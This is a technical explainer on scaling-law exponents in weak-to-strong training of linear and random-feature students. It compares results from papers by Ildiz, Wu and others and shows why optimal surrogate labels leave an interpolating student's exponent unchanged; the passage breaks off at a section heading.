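# Weak supervision and scaling-law exponents in linear student models

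## Weak supervisors, linear students and scaling exponents

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels a set of inputs, and a stronger model then learns from those labels without access to the correct answers. The stronger model often reproduces only some of its supervisor's mistakes and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) when they fine-tuned language models on labels from much smaller ones. The procedure stands in for the AI safety problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues still treat weak-to-strong supervision as an open research problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

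The weak model is called the *teacher*. It learns from true labels, and the *student* learns from the teacher's predictions, called *pseudo-labels*. Some of the theory replaces the teacher with a *surrogate*, a labeling rule that the theorist can choose freely and that need not come from training.

The error of a trained model often falls as a power of the amount of data: error ≈ C·n^(−g), where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant and g is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line whose height depends on C and slope on g. Weak labels can shift the line or tilt it. If they only shift it, they change the amount of data needed by the same factor at every scale, and a small experiment gives a fair idea of a large one. If they tilt it, the proportional change in data needed grows with scale. There is some reason to worry about slopes. *Scaling Laws For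 Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often weaker systems would succeed in overseeing stronger ones in four games. At a gap of 400 points on the Elo rating scale, success rates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, and they fell further as the gap widened.

Nobody can derive g for a large language model from first principles. For linear models people can, usually through a *deterministic equivalent*, a formula without randomness that approximates the random test error of a large model. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, proved that for one kind of linear student even the best possible surrogate leaves g unchanged. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, proved that another kind of student can have a better g than a badly tuned teacher.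 The two theorems sound like opposite answers, but they are about different students and different comparisons. (Marco Mondelli is an author of both papers.)

### Linear students

*Linear regression* predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. For example, it might predict a house's price by adding a fixed amount per square metre of floor and another per year of age. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the total squared error on the training data.

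Least squares normally has one solution when there are more examples than features, but with fewer examples than features, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training labels perfectly. *Minimum-norm interpolation* chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For example, if a single training example has features (2, 1) and label 5, the coefficients (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1) all fit it. Their sums of squares are 6.25, 25 and 5, and (2, 1) has the smallest sum of any exact fit. The larger feature gets the larger coefficient, even though either feature alone could fit the label. With many examples, the method is generally biased towards directions in which the features vary a lot.

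*Ridge regression* minimises the total squared error plus a penalty ρ times the sum of squared coefficients, so it no longer fits the labels exactly. With ρ = 5, the example above yields the coefficients (1, 0.5) and a prediction of 2.5 instead of 5. This is a sensible precaution if much of the label was noise, but a poor fit if the label was accurate. As ρ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (2, 1), which is why researchers also call minimum-norm interpolation "ridgeless" regression.

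A *random-feature* model applies the same regression to features that a random draw has produced. Its prediction is

f̂(x) = p^(−1/2) · Σ_j a_j φ(x; w_j),

where j runs from 1 to p. The weights w_j come from a random draw and stay frozen; training adjusts only the outer coefficients a_j. One choice of φ in the simulations of Wu and colleagues is tanh(w·x), and with it the model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer never learns. The number p is the model's width. It limits how many independent patterns the model can express, so width gives "weak" and "strong" a plain meaning, although in some of the results below the student is no wider than its teacher.

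*Excess risk* is the expected squared difference between a model's prediction and the true function on a new input. It excludes label noise, which no model could predict. If that noise has variance 1 and a model's mean squared error on new noisy labels is 1.3, the model's excess risk is 0.3. A student's excess risk is measured against the true function, even though the student learned only from pseudo-labels. Below, "error" means excess risk unless otherwise noted.

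### Power laws for the features and the target

An exponent in the error needs some regularity in the problem. The standard assumption has two parts. First rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated, and order the resulting directions from the most to the least variable. The variance in direction i is then

λ_i = i^(−α), with α above 1.

With α = 2, the tenth direction has one hundredth of the first direction's variance. The condition α > 1 keeps the total variance finite even with infinitely many directions.

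The other part concerns the function to be learned. Its *energy* in direction i, meaning the part of its variance that lies along that direction, is

i^(−(1+2αr)), with r above 0.

The source exponent r measures how smooth the target is relative to the features. If α is again 2, the energies fall as i^(−2) when r = 1/4, and the first direction holds about 61% of the total. Raising r to 1 makes the energies fall as i^(−5), and the first direction's share rises to about 96%. A large r therefore means an easy target, with most of its energy in the directions a model learns first. When r is above 1/2, the target's coefficients on the original features have a finite sum of squares. Below 1/2 that sum diverges, though the energies still have a finite sum.

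Ildiz and colleagues describe the target with a single exponent, writing its energy as i^(−β), so β = 1 + 2αr. Their main example has α = 2 and β = 1.5, which gives r = 1/8, a rather rough target.

### What a constant is worth, and an exponent

Suppose better labels multiply the error by a factor c below 1 and leave g alone. Because

c·C·n^(−g) = C·(c^(−1/g)·n)^(−g),

the improved model with n examples performs like the old one with c^(−1/g)·n examples. The data multiple c^(−1/g) does not contain n. At g = 0.5, an error 38% lower (c = 0.62) is worth 0.62^(−2) ≈ 2.6 times the data, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion. These are not arbitrary numbers. In the illustrative setting of Ildiz and colleagues, without label noise and with n large, g is 0.5 and their formulas put the error under the best possible surrogate about 38% below the error under true labels.

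If instead the exponent rises from g to g′ and C stays the same, the old model needs n^(g′/g) examples to match the new one trained on n, which is n^(g′/g − 1) times as many. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes this multiple n^0.2, which is about 4 at a thousand examples, 16 at a million and 63 at a billion.

Improving only the constant can still matter a lot when g is small, because the equivalent increase in data depends on the power 1/g. At g = 0.1, the same 38% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 120 times the data. A better exponent can also come with a worse constant. A change that raises g from 0.5 to 0.6 and doubles C hurts below 2^10 = 1,024 examples and helps above that.

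Research on language models has found both cases. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives an example of a constant factor by modeling randomly flipped binary labels as a reduction in the effective size of the dataset. If a share η of the labels is wrong, D examples are equivalent to (1−2η)²·D correctly labeled ones, so a dataset with one label in ten wrong is worth 64% of its size, however large it is. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar distinction for compute, separating algorithmic gains that act as a fixed multiplier from gains in the exponent, whose multiplier grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, to Transformers brought larger gains at larger scales, and warns that such gains can look modest in small experiments.

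Random label flips are independent across examples, so they average out as the number of labels grows. A trained teacher's error is a fixed function of the input, so more pseudo-labels only determine that function more precisely. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, include the extreme case, in which an interpolating linear student with at least as many pseudo-labels as features recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly, including their errors. Pseudo-labels from one fixed, imperfect teacher therefore cannot in general drive the student's error to zero, and a student's scaling exponent is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes growth in the student's pseudo-labels or in the teacher's training labels.

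### Four comparisons

Let n_t be the number of true labels the teacher receives and n_s the number of pseudo-labels the student receives. The literature compares the student with four different baselines, which are easy to confuse in claims about "improving the scaling law".

| Student compared with | What grows | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The same student trained on true labels | n_s, equal on both sides | Ildiz and colleagues |
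| Its own teacher, however well or badly tuned | n_t, with n_s tied to it | Wu and colleagues |
| The best-tuned teacher of the same type | n_t | Wu and colleagues |
| The minimax rate | n_t | Wu and colleagues |

The comparison with a student trained on true labels measures how the error changes when n_s pseudo-labels replace n_s true labels, so it tests label quality at a fixed quantity. When the pseudo-labels come from a surrogate, the comparison leaves out what building the surrogate would require. The best surrogate depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. The comparison therefore favors pseudo-labels, which makes a negative result stronger evidence against them.

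Comparing the student with its own teacher shows whether the second stage was worth running. True labels are the scarce resource here, so their number, n_t, is the natural quantity to scale. Wu and colleagues make every other quantity a power of n_t, including both widths, both ridge penalties and the number of pseudo-labels, n_s. If n_s = n_t^1.5, for instance, ten thousand true labels go with a million pseudo-labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi also measure the student against its actual teacher, and they state that Ildiz and colleagues use the other benchmark. The weakness of this comparison is that a bad enough teacher is easy to beat, so an exponent better than the teacher's may reflect a good student or just a badly set ridge penalty in the first stage.

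That objection no longer applies once the teacher's width and ridge penalty are the best available for its n_t labels. But what counts as "best-tuned" depends on what can be tuned. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student with a better-structured penalty, one that weights directions differently, can beat a teacher whose own penalty is optimal. This result concerns the size of the error and doesn't settle whether the exponent changes.

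The *minimax rate* is the fastest decay of error that any method can guarantee over a whole class of targets as the number of labels grows, so it does not depend on a particular family of models. For the power laws above, with label noise of constant size, the rate is n_t^(−2αr/(1+2αr)), a formula Wu and colleagues take from Caponnetto and De Vito (2007). With α = 2 and r = 1/4 the exponent is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many true labels. Only true labels count, because pseudo-labels carry no information about the target beyond what the teacher extracted from its n_t examples. The rate limits guarantees over the whole class, so it does not rule out faster learning of a particular target.

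Label noise can change a scaling exponent even without a weak supervisor. Ildiz and colleagues assume that the noise variance shrinks at least as fast as the noiseless error, because constant noise would swamp the part of the signal they want to study. Under this assumption, an interpolating student trained on true labels has the exponent 2αr = 0.5 at α = 2 and r = 1/8. The minimax exponent at the same α and r is 1/3, but it assumes constant noise, so the difference does not show that interpolation beats the best possible method.

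Experiments with neural networks often report *performance gap recovered*, the fraction of the performance gap between the teacher and the true-label student that the weakly supervised student closes. Burns and colleagues introduced this score, and Wen and colleagues still use it. It describes a single scale and can hide a large difference between the two students' errors. If both students' errors fall faster than the teacher's, a version of the score computed from errors tends to 1 even when the weakly supervised student's error stays ten times as large as the true-label student's.

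Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, increase the teacher's width instead of the number of samples and compare the student with its own teacher. They train the teacher on the whole population of inputs, so limited width is its only source of error and n_t drops out.

### One set of symbols

The papers use conflicting notation. Ildiz and colleagues call the student the "target model" and mark it with a subscript t, and they use s for the surrogate. Wu and colleagues do nearly the reverse, using t for the teacher and s for the student. The most confusing symbol is τ_t. Ildiz and colleagues use it for the student's *effective ridge*, the penalty that limited data imposes even when nobody sets one, while Wu and colleagues use τ_t² for the variance of the noise in the teacher's labels.

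From here on, t marks the teacher, s marks the student, τ is an effective ridge, σ² is label noise, and ρ is a chosen ridge penalty.

| Quantity | Common symbol | Ildiz and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Zeinalpour and Najafi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for the teacher | n_t | m | n_t | n |
| Pseudo-labels for the student | n_s | n | n_s | m |
| Random-feature widths, teacher and student | p_t, p_s | none | p_t, p_s | N_T, N_S |
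| Ridge penalties, teacher and student | ρ_t, ρ_s | none | λ_t, λ_s | none |
| Student's effective ridge | τ_s | τ_t | μ_(s,2) | not needed here |
| Noise variance in the teacher's labels | σ² | σ_s² | τ_t² | σ² |
| Feature variance in direction i | λ_i | λ_i | ξ_i² | λ_i |
| Target energy in direction i | i^(−(1+2αr)) | i^(−β) | i^(−(1+2αr)) | i^(−α), on average |

The last row applies to the power-law settings. Zeinalpour and Najafi draw the target's coefficients at random with equal variance in every direction, so the energies follow the feature variances. In the common notation, this gives r = (α−1)/(2α), which is 1/4 at α = 2.

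Ildiz and colleagues add fresh noise to the surrogate's predictions to make their pseudo-labels, whereas Wu and colleagues use the teacher's predictions without added noise. In Oliveira and Paquette's work, α describes the teacher's width, not the spectrum. Their teacher has d^α neurons for inputs of dimension d.

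## How a student trained on true labels gets its exponent

A teacher and a student trained on true labels are both ridge regressions on n noisy examples. Their scaling exponents depend on the spectrum exponent α, the source exponent r, the label noise σ² and the ridge penalty ρ. Caponnetto and De Vito found the best attainable exponent for noisy labels in 2007, and later papers derived the exponents for other penalties and for clean labels. Most of the calculation is counting the feature directions the model learns.

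The running example has α = 2 and r = 1/2, so the feature variances fall as i^(−2) and the target's energies as i^(−3).

### Limited data act like a penalty

Suppose there are 400 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and 100 examples without label noise. Minimum-norm interpolation can recover only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the span of the 100 training inputs. That span is a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 400-dimensional space, so on average each fitted coefficient is a quarter of the true one.

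Ridge regression can produce the same shrinkage with unlimited data. It minimizes the mean squared error plus τ times the sum of squared coefficients, which multiplies the coefficient on a feature of variance λ by λ/(λ+τ). With λ = 1 and τ = 3, that factor is 1/4. On average, the interpolator behaves as if it had unlimited data and a penalty of 3, although its actual penalty is zero. The number τ is called the effective ridge, and Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe this effect as a renormalization of the ridge, a term borrowed from physics.

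When the variances differ and ρ may be positive, τ solves

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = n − ρ/τ.

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) gives this form for a model of unlimited width. The i-th term on the left is the share of direction i that the model learns, and the missing share is ζ_i = τ/(λ_i+τ). Without a penalty, the learned shares add up to n, the number of examples, and are spread unevenly over all the directions. A positive penalty lowers the total.

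With power-law variances, the learned share is close to 1 for the early directions and close to 0 for the late ones. It passes 1/2 where i^(−α) = τ, so the model effectively learns the first τ^(−1/α) directions. Writing this number as n^z gives the exponent z that appears in all the later formulas.

How large z is depends on whether the chosen penalty or the shortage of data contributes more to τ. If the penalty dominates, τ ≈ ρ/n. Setting ρ = n^(−γ) then gives τ ≈ n^(−(1+γ)), and the model learns about n^((1+γ)/α) directions. If the penalty is negligible, the sum on the left must equal n by itself. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

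τ ≈ c·n^(−α), with c = (π/(α·sin(π/α)))^α,

a constant that Ildiz and colleagues also derive. At α = 2, c is π²/4 ≈ 2.47, and the learned share falls to one half at direction 0.64·n. The number of learned directions is proportional to n, so z = 1. Both cases together give

z = min((1+γ)/α, 1).

The penalty stops mattering once it is below about n^(1−α), which is 1/n in the running example. A narrow model's width also caps z, but at α = 2 and r = 1/2, a width of order n^(1/3) is enough for the best exponent.

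The penalty with strength ρ is added to the *total* squared error. Some papers use the mean squared error instead, so their penalty strength equals ρ/n. This difference is easy to overlook in code and has a large effect on exponents. If ρ/n is held constant, ρ grows in proportion to n. Then τ never shrinks, z is 0, and the error stops falling however much data is added. In the running example, holding ρ/n at 0.1 leaves an error of about 0.05.

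### Bias, variance and the best penalty

Once τ is known, the error follows from a single formula:

error ≈ (B + σ²Ω)/(1 − Ω),

where B = Σ_i i^(−(1+2αr))·ζ_i² and Ω = (1/n)·Σ_i (1−ζ_i)².

B is the sum of the target's energy in each direction, weighted by the square of the share that the model misses. Ω is the overfitting factor. According to Atanasov and colleagues, when the labels are clean, Ω is the fraction of the error that comes from the random draw of training inputs. Because 1/(1−Ω) stays bounded in all the cases below, it changes constants but not exponents.

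The formula is an approximation, and researchers have justified it to different degrees. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, derived the exponents using a limit that they could not fully justify, then found that simulations matched. Defilippis and colleagues proved a bound on the approximation's error, assuming that the features concentrate well around their averages. Their bound is typically of order n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2) times the predicted error, where p is the width. Establishing exponents requires a relative bound like this, because an absolute accuracy of 0.01 would be useless for an error of one in a million. The proof covers the best penalty and penalties slightly below the point where they stop mattering, but not a penalty of exactly zero. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the answer might depend on whether one removes the penalty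 before or after the number of features goes to infinity.

Call the number of learned directions m = n^z. Beyond direction m the model learns almost nothing, and the energy out there is about

Σ_{i>m} i^(−(1+2αr)) ≈ m^(−2αr)/(2αr).

The directions before m also leave some error, because the model shrinks them a little. For these ζ_i ≈ τ·i^α, so direction i contributes about τ²·i^(2α(1−r)−1). If r is below 1, the sum of these terms grows with m and comes mostly from the directions near m. It works out to order m^(−2αr) again. The bias is therefore

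n^(−2αr·z) for r below 1.

Noise pulls the other way. An ordinary least-squares fit with m coefficients and n noisy labels has an error of about σ²·m/n, because the estimate in each direction picks up about σ²/n. In ridge regression Ω plays the part of m/n, and the variance is of order

σ²·n^(z−1).

Learning more directions lowers the bias and raises the variance. The error falls fastest when the exponents 2αr·z and 1−z are equal, which happens at

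z = 1/(1+2αr), with error exponent 2αr/(1+2αr).

In the running example, z = 1/3 and the error falls as n^(−2/3). From z = (1+γ)/α we get γ = −1/3, so the best penalty grows as n^(1/3). It has to grow because the total squared error grows with n. But the penalty grows more slowly than n, so the effective ridge still shrinks. The size of the noise affects only the constant in front of n^(1/3).

Putting numbers into the formula shows how much the penalty matters:

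| Penalty ρ | Noise variance | Directions learned at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(2/3) | 1 | 3 | 0.051 | 0.0050 | 1/3 |
| n^(1/3) | 1 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.00013 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 0.025 | 0.00079 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 637 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 637 | 2.5·10^(−6) | 2.5·10^(−12) | 2 |

With a thousand examples, a fixed penalty of 1 gives twice the error of a penalty of n^(1/3). With a million examples, it gives six times the error. The two models have the same features and data, so the worse exponent comes entirely from the penalty.

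### The minimax rate, and where ridge falls short of it

The exponent 2αr/(1+2αr) is also the minimax exponent for labels with constant noise. A rough count of directions gives the same exponent. Estimating the target along direction i adds an error of about σ²/n, while leaving that direction out adds an error equal to the target's energy there, i^(−(1+2αr)). An ideal method would estimate only the directions whose energy exceeds σ²/n. There are about n^(1/(1+2αr)) of these, ignoring the constant, and multiplying by σ²/n gives the minimax rate.

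Tuned ridge regression attains this rate for r up to 1, but its rate stops improving as r increases further, because the ridge penalty shrinks every direction, including those that the data determine very well. Even when the target lies entirely along direction 1, which is about as easy as a target can be, the model misses a share ζ_1 ≈ τ of it, for an error of about τ². Moving energy from the late directions to the early ones cannot remove this error.

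The sum over directions before m makes this precise. When r is above 1, the terms τ²·i^(2α(1−r)−1) fall so fast that the first few directions dominate, and the sum is of order τ² = m^(−2α) whatever r is. (At r = 1 exactly, there is an extra factor of log m.) So the general formulas replace r with min(r,1):

| Quantity | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Bias | n^(−2α·min(r,1)·z) |
| Variance, with constant noise | n^(z−1) |
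| Best z | 1/(1+2α·min(r,1)) |
| Best exponent | 2α·min(r,1)/(1+2α·min(r,1)) |

Wu and colleagues take these as the teacher's exponents. At α = 2, ridge can't achieve an exponent above 4/5, while the minimax exponent is 8/9 at r = 2 and approaches 1 for very smooth targets. This limit comes from ridge, not the data. Early-stopped gradient descent does not saturate in the same way, because after t steps of size η it leaves a residual of roughly (1−ηλ_i)^t in direction i, which vanishes exponentially fast in the top directions.

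### Interpolation, with and without noise

An interpolating model has z = 1, meaning it learns a number of directions proportional to n. This is best for the bias but worst for the variance. The variance exponent 1−z is zero, so with constant noise the error levels off.

The height of the plateau is easy to work out. Without a penalty the learned shares 1−ζ_i add up to n. For power-law variances and large n, their squares add up to (1−1/α)·n, and therefore

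Ω → (α−1)/α and σ²Ω/(1−Ω) → (α−1)·σ².

At α = 2 the plateau is σ², so the model's predictions on new inputs are about as far from the truth as the noisy labels it trained on. The plateau is lower when the spectrum decays more slowly. At α = 1.1 it is only 0.1·σ², because much of the noise goes into many low-variance directions, which barely affect predictions. Cui and colleagues connect this to *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. For any fixed α above 1, though, the plateau is above zero, and more data does not lower it.

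Without noise, only the bias is left, and z = 1 becomes the right choice. The error then falls as

n^(−2α·min(r,1)),

which is n^(−2) in the running example. Any sizeable ridge penalty makes the exponent worse. The exponent 2 is three times the tuned exponent for noisy labels, but only because the labels are clean.

Such differences once puzzled researchers. Cui and colleagues describe two papers from 2020 that reported faster exponents for kernel regression, the infinite-width limit of a random-feature model, than the classical theory allowed. Cui and colleagues showed that the exponents differed because the newer papers used clean labels. One of the two papers had attributed the difference to typical data being easier than the worst case, but Cui and colleagues found that the classical exponents hold on typical Gaussian data too.

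They also showed that a single model can pass from one exponent to the other as the data grow. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the fast phase ends at around

n ≈ σ^(−1/(α·min(r,1))).

In the running example with σ = 0.001, this is on the order of a thousand examples. Until then, the error falls as n^(−2), as if the labels were clean. Beyond that point, an interpolator's error levels off at about 10^(−6), while a tuned ridge model's error keeps falling, but as n^(−2/3). An exponent measured only on the early part of such a curve would greatly overstate how fast the error falls later.

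The theory does reasonably well on small real datasets. Cui and colleagues estimated α and r from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a table of superconducting materials. They then added artificial noise to the labels and predicted the learning curves without fitting to them. The predicted slopes agreed well with the measured ones, and the unpenalized models levelled off under heavy noise. But real spectra follow a power law only over part of their range, and the researchers picked that part by eye.

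The estimates of r were between about 0.05 and 0.15, so these targets are far from saturation. Such small values also make the two regimes harder to distinguish. For MNIST with one of the kernels, α = 1.2 and r = 0.15, so the exponent is 0.36 without noise and about 0.26 with noise and a tuned penalty. For the superconductor data, the two exponents are about 0.25 and 0.20, and the experiment did not clearly distinguish them.

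### Training steps in place of a penalty

Large models rarely rely on an explicit ridge penalty. They train by *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the coefficients a little after each example or small batch, and stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) derives the exponents for this kind of training with repeated passes over the same data.

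In these bounds, the student learns roughly L^(1/α) directions in L steps of constant size, ignoring logarithmic factors. The variance is the number of learned directions divided by n, as for ridge. One pass over the data takes L = n steps, so z = 1/α, the same as for a fixed ridge penalty of 1. The best z is 1/(1+2αr). If α is larger than 1+2αr, the student learns too few directions in one pass, and its error is mostly bias.

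The main example of Ildiz and colleagues has a rather rough target, with α = 2 and r = 1/8. In one pass, the student learns n^(1/2) directions when n^(2/3) would be best, and its error falls as n^(−1/4). Lin and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough model, training for about n^(4/3) steps improves this to n^(−1/3), the minimax rate. With a million examples, this takes roughly a hundred passes, and until then a repeated example reduces the error about as much as a new one. Lin and colleagues cite language-model experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) in which repeated examples were approximately as useful as new ones for up to four passes.

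Extra passes over the same labels can therefore improve the exponent by raising z towards its best value. This requires a rough enough target, with r at most (α−1)/(2α), which is 1/4 at α = 2. The target in the running example is smoother, and one pass at a constant step size already learns n^(1/2) directions, more than the optimal n^(1/3), so more passes would only fit more noise.

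## Why the best choice of labels leaves an interpolating student's exponent unchanged

When an interpolating student is trained on n clean true labels, its error falls as n^(−2α·min(r,1)). Ildiz and colleagues asked how much lower the error could go if someone who knew the target perfectly chose the surrogate to suit the student. Labeling with the true coefficients usually doesn't give the lowest error, but no surrogate improves the exponent.

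### What the labels can change

Let θ_i be the target's coefficient in direction i and θ^s_i the surrogate's. With noise of variance σ² in the pseudo-labels, the student's error is approximately

Σ_i λ_i·((1−ζ_i)·θ^s_i − θ_i)² + (Ω/(1−Ω))·(Σ_i λ_i·ζ_i²·(θ^s_i)² + σ²).

The missed shares ζ_i and the overfitting factor Ω depend on the feature variances and on n. The surrogate has no effect on either.

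The sum on the left measures the gap between the student's average coefficients and the true ones. The student shrinks each coefficient by a factor of 1−ζ_i, so a surrogate could cancel the shrinkage by using θ_i/(1−ζ_i) in place of θ_i. But these larger coefficients increase the rest of the formula, because they enlarge the part of the surrogate that the student fails to learn. An interpolating student has to fit its labels exactly, including this unlearned part. It fits that part as it fits noise, using whatever combination of features happens to match it in the training sample, so the unlearned part appears next to σ² in the formula.

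In the earlier example of 400 features with variance 1 and 100 clean labels, the true coefficients are the best surrogate. They give an error of 0.75 times the target's energy. The student shrinks every coefficient to a quarter of its size on average. Multiplying the surrogate's coefficients by four removes this shrinkage, but the leftover then causes an error of three times the target's energy. A surrogate of zero, which teaches the student nothing, gives an error equal to the target's energy.

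When the variances differ, something better is available. Each direction contributes its own terms to the formula, so the designer can minimize them one at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ^s_i = u_i·θ_i, with the multiplier

u_i = (1−ζ_i) / ((1−ζ_i)² + (Ω/(1−Ω))·ζ_i²).

The multiplier is above 1 when ζ_i is below 1−Ω, and below 1 when ζ_i is above it. So the best surrogate amplifies the directions the student learns well and shrinks the ones it learns badly. The noise variance does not appear in u_i, because the noise term σ²Ω/(1−Ω) is the same for every surrogate.

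Ildiz and colleagues also considered a simpler surrogate, a *mask*, which uses the true coefficient in some directions and zero in the others. A direction adds ζ_i²/(1−Ω) times its energy to the error if the mask keeps it, and adds its energy if the mask drops it. The best mask therefore drops the directions in which ζ_i² is above 1−Ω.

With α = 2 and many examples, Ω is 1/2 and the formulas give these values, with errors as multiples of each direction's energy:

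| Direction | Share missed, ζ_i | Best multiplier, u_i | Error, true labels | Error, best surrogate | Error, best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·n | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 0.4·n | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.64·n | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| n | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 2·n | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5·n | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1 |

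The amplification is mild, peaking at about 21% near direction 0.41·n and stopping at 0.64·n. The late directions matter more. There, a student trained on true labels has nearly twice the error it would have if it predicted nothing, because it learns almost none of the signal but still has to fit it. Removing that signal from the labels removes the extra error. The best mask keeps roughly the first 0.99·n directions.

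The mask connects this to weak supervision. A model that sees only the first 0.99·n features, and has enough data to learn their coefficients perfectly, is weaker than the student in that it sees fewer features, but its labels are still better for the student than true labels. This doesn't establish that such a model arises in practice, and in a small image-classification test by Ildiz and colleagues, the weak networks' labels did not beat true ones.

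All of this requires more features than examples. With n above the number of features p, least squares no longer shrinks anything. The error becomes

Σ_i λ_i·(θ^s_i − θ_i)² + σ²·p/(n−p),

and any departure from the true coefficients makes it larger. A mask cannot help either. The student now learns every coefficient that the labels contain, so it would learn the zeros too.

### The exponent stays the same

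For power-law features and targets, with energies i^(−β), Ildiz and colleagues proved that the error of the formula falls as

- n^(−(β−1)) if β is below 2α+1,
- n^(−2α) if β is above 2α+1,

whether the labels come from the true coefficients or from the best surrogate. They proved the same for the best mask. Since β = 1+2αr, these are the exponents 2αr and 2α that an interpolating student has on clean labels.

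The result relies on the assumption that the noise shrinks. If the noise were constant, both students' errors would level off at about (α−1)·σ² or slightly above, and a surrogate could not lower that plateau.

Their proof for rough targets looks at a band of directions around n, in which even the best surrogate leaves a fixed fraction of the energy unlearned. A shorter argument, which is not in their paper, also bounds the constant. Put the best multiplier back into the error formula and divide by the error on true labels. Without noise, the ratio in direction i is

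Ω(1−Ω) / ((1−Ω)(1−ζ_i)² + Ω·ζ_i²).

The denominator is a parabola in ζ_i with its minimum, Ω(1−Ω), at ζ_i = 1−Ω, where the ratio is 1. The ratio falls to Ω at ζ_i = 0 and to 1−Ω at ζ_i = 1. The best surrogate therefore leaves at least a fraction min(Ω, 1−Ω) of the original error in every direction, and so of the total error. Noise adds equally to both errors, which only brings the ratio closer to 1. For an interpolating student, Ω tends to (α−1)/α, which is strictly between 0 and 1. The two errors therefore stay within a constant factor of each other and have the same exponent.

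At α = 2 the factor is 1/2, so perfect labels can at best halve the error. For r below 1 the exact ratio of the total errors, for large n, is

cos(πr)/(2−4r).

This factor tends to 1/2 both for very rough targets and as r approaches 1. It peaks at π/4 ≈ 0.79 when r = 1/2, the smoothness of the running example. Other spectra can give a larger reduction in error. At α = 1.1 and r above 1, the best surrogate reduces the error about elevenfold, because Ω is 1/11 and nearly all the error is in the first few directions. With an exponent of 2.2, achieving the same reduction without the surrogate would take about three times as much data.

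For the main example of Ildiz and colleagues, with α = 2 and β = 1.5, replacing the sums with integrals gives the following errors for large n without noise:

| Labels | Error | Relative to true labels | Equivalent data multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 4.18·n^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 |
| Best mask | 2.66·n^(−1/2) | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Best surrogate | 2.57·n^(−1/2) | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Best labels of any kind | 2.16·n^(−1/2) | 0.52 | 3.7 |

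The mask achieves about 94% of the best surrogate's improvement, so nearly all the benefit comes from clearing the tail and little from fine-tuning the multipliers. In the running example, where r = 1/2, the best surrogate lowers the error by 21%. Because the error falls as n^(−2), only 13% more data would give the same reduction.

The last row of the table answers an obvious objection. A surrogate is a single coefficient vector, fixed before anyone draws the training inputs. Perhaps a designer who saw the inputs first, and then chose each label separately, could do better. To see how much better, note that the minimum-norm solution is always a weighted sum of the n training inputs. Labels affect only the weights. Suppose the designer could set these weights directly to bring the student as close to the target as possible. The remaining error is the squared distance from the target to a random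 n-dimensional subspace, and the usual approximation puts it at

Σ_i i^(−β)·τ′/(λ_i² + τ′), where τ′ solves Σ_i λ_i²/(λ_i² + τ′) = n.

For power-law variances, τ′ is of order n^(−2α), and the error again falls as n^(−(β−1)) or n^(−2α), with the boundary between the two cases still at β = 2α+1. So hand-picked labels improve the constant somewhat further but do not change the exponent. The number of training inputs limits the student. It also limits ridge students on the same features, because their solutions are also weighted sums of the training inputs.

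### Simulations with finitely many features

Ildiz and colleagues checked the formulas on a model with 500 features and between 50 and 450 examples, again with α = 2 and β = 1.5. The measured errors matched the predicted curves for true labels, the best surrogate and the best mask. The surrogate curves were lower than the true-label curve and had a similar shape.

On logarithmic axes, the curves are straight for small n and bend as n approaches 500, because the model is finite and its target has no energy beyond direction 500. At n = 200 the formulas give a noiseless error of about 0.12 on true labels, while the infinite power law would give 0.30. Good labels also help less. The best mask reduces the error to about 0.09 and the best surrogate to about 0.08, a reduction of 30% instead of 38%. The surrogate stops amplifying near direction 126, and the mask cuts off near direction 204.

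When the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,000 features and the same sample sizes, the lines became straighter, as the theory predicts. This result supports the claim about exponents more directly than the smaller experiment does, but the sample sizes still span less than a factor of ten. Over that range, an exponent difference of 0.05 would change the ratio between two errors by only about 12%, so the derivation is stronger evidence than the plots.

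### What the theorem covers

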